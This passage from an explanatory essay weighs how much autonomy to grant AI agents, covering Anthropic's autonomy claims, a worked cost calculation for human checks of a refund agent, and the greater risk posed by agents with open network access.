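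Anthropic goes further and claims that models can already handle more autonomy than people give them. It bases this partly on a comparison between METR's time horizon of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and the roughly 42 minutes that Claude Code worked in its longest turns. Anthropic acknowledges that the first number measures how hard a task is for a person and the second measures elapsed time, so the gap is weak evidence. The doubling of the success rate on its staff's hardest tasks is better evidence, at least for software that people can test and correct.

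The shop using the refund agent can weigh delay against risk in dollars. If a clerk takes five minutes to check a $500 refund and earns $30 an hour, each check costs $2.50. After 600 clean refunds of that size, the upper bound on the average loss is also $2.50 per refund. Checking the next 2,400, to reach 3,000, would cost $6,000 to prevent losses that are unlikely to exceed that and will probably be far smaller. If money is all that is at stake, the shop should stop checking every refund well before it reaches 3,000, but keep checking a sample and keep a daily cap.

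That reasoning depends on the worst error costing $500. An agent with open network access and permission to run its own programs has no such limit on the damage it can do, and it may harm outsiders who gained nothing from its work. Some developers of such agents accept that this calls for delay. Fortune (2026) reported that in September OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, urged AI companies to slow down voluntarily and called for mandatory safety rules.
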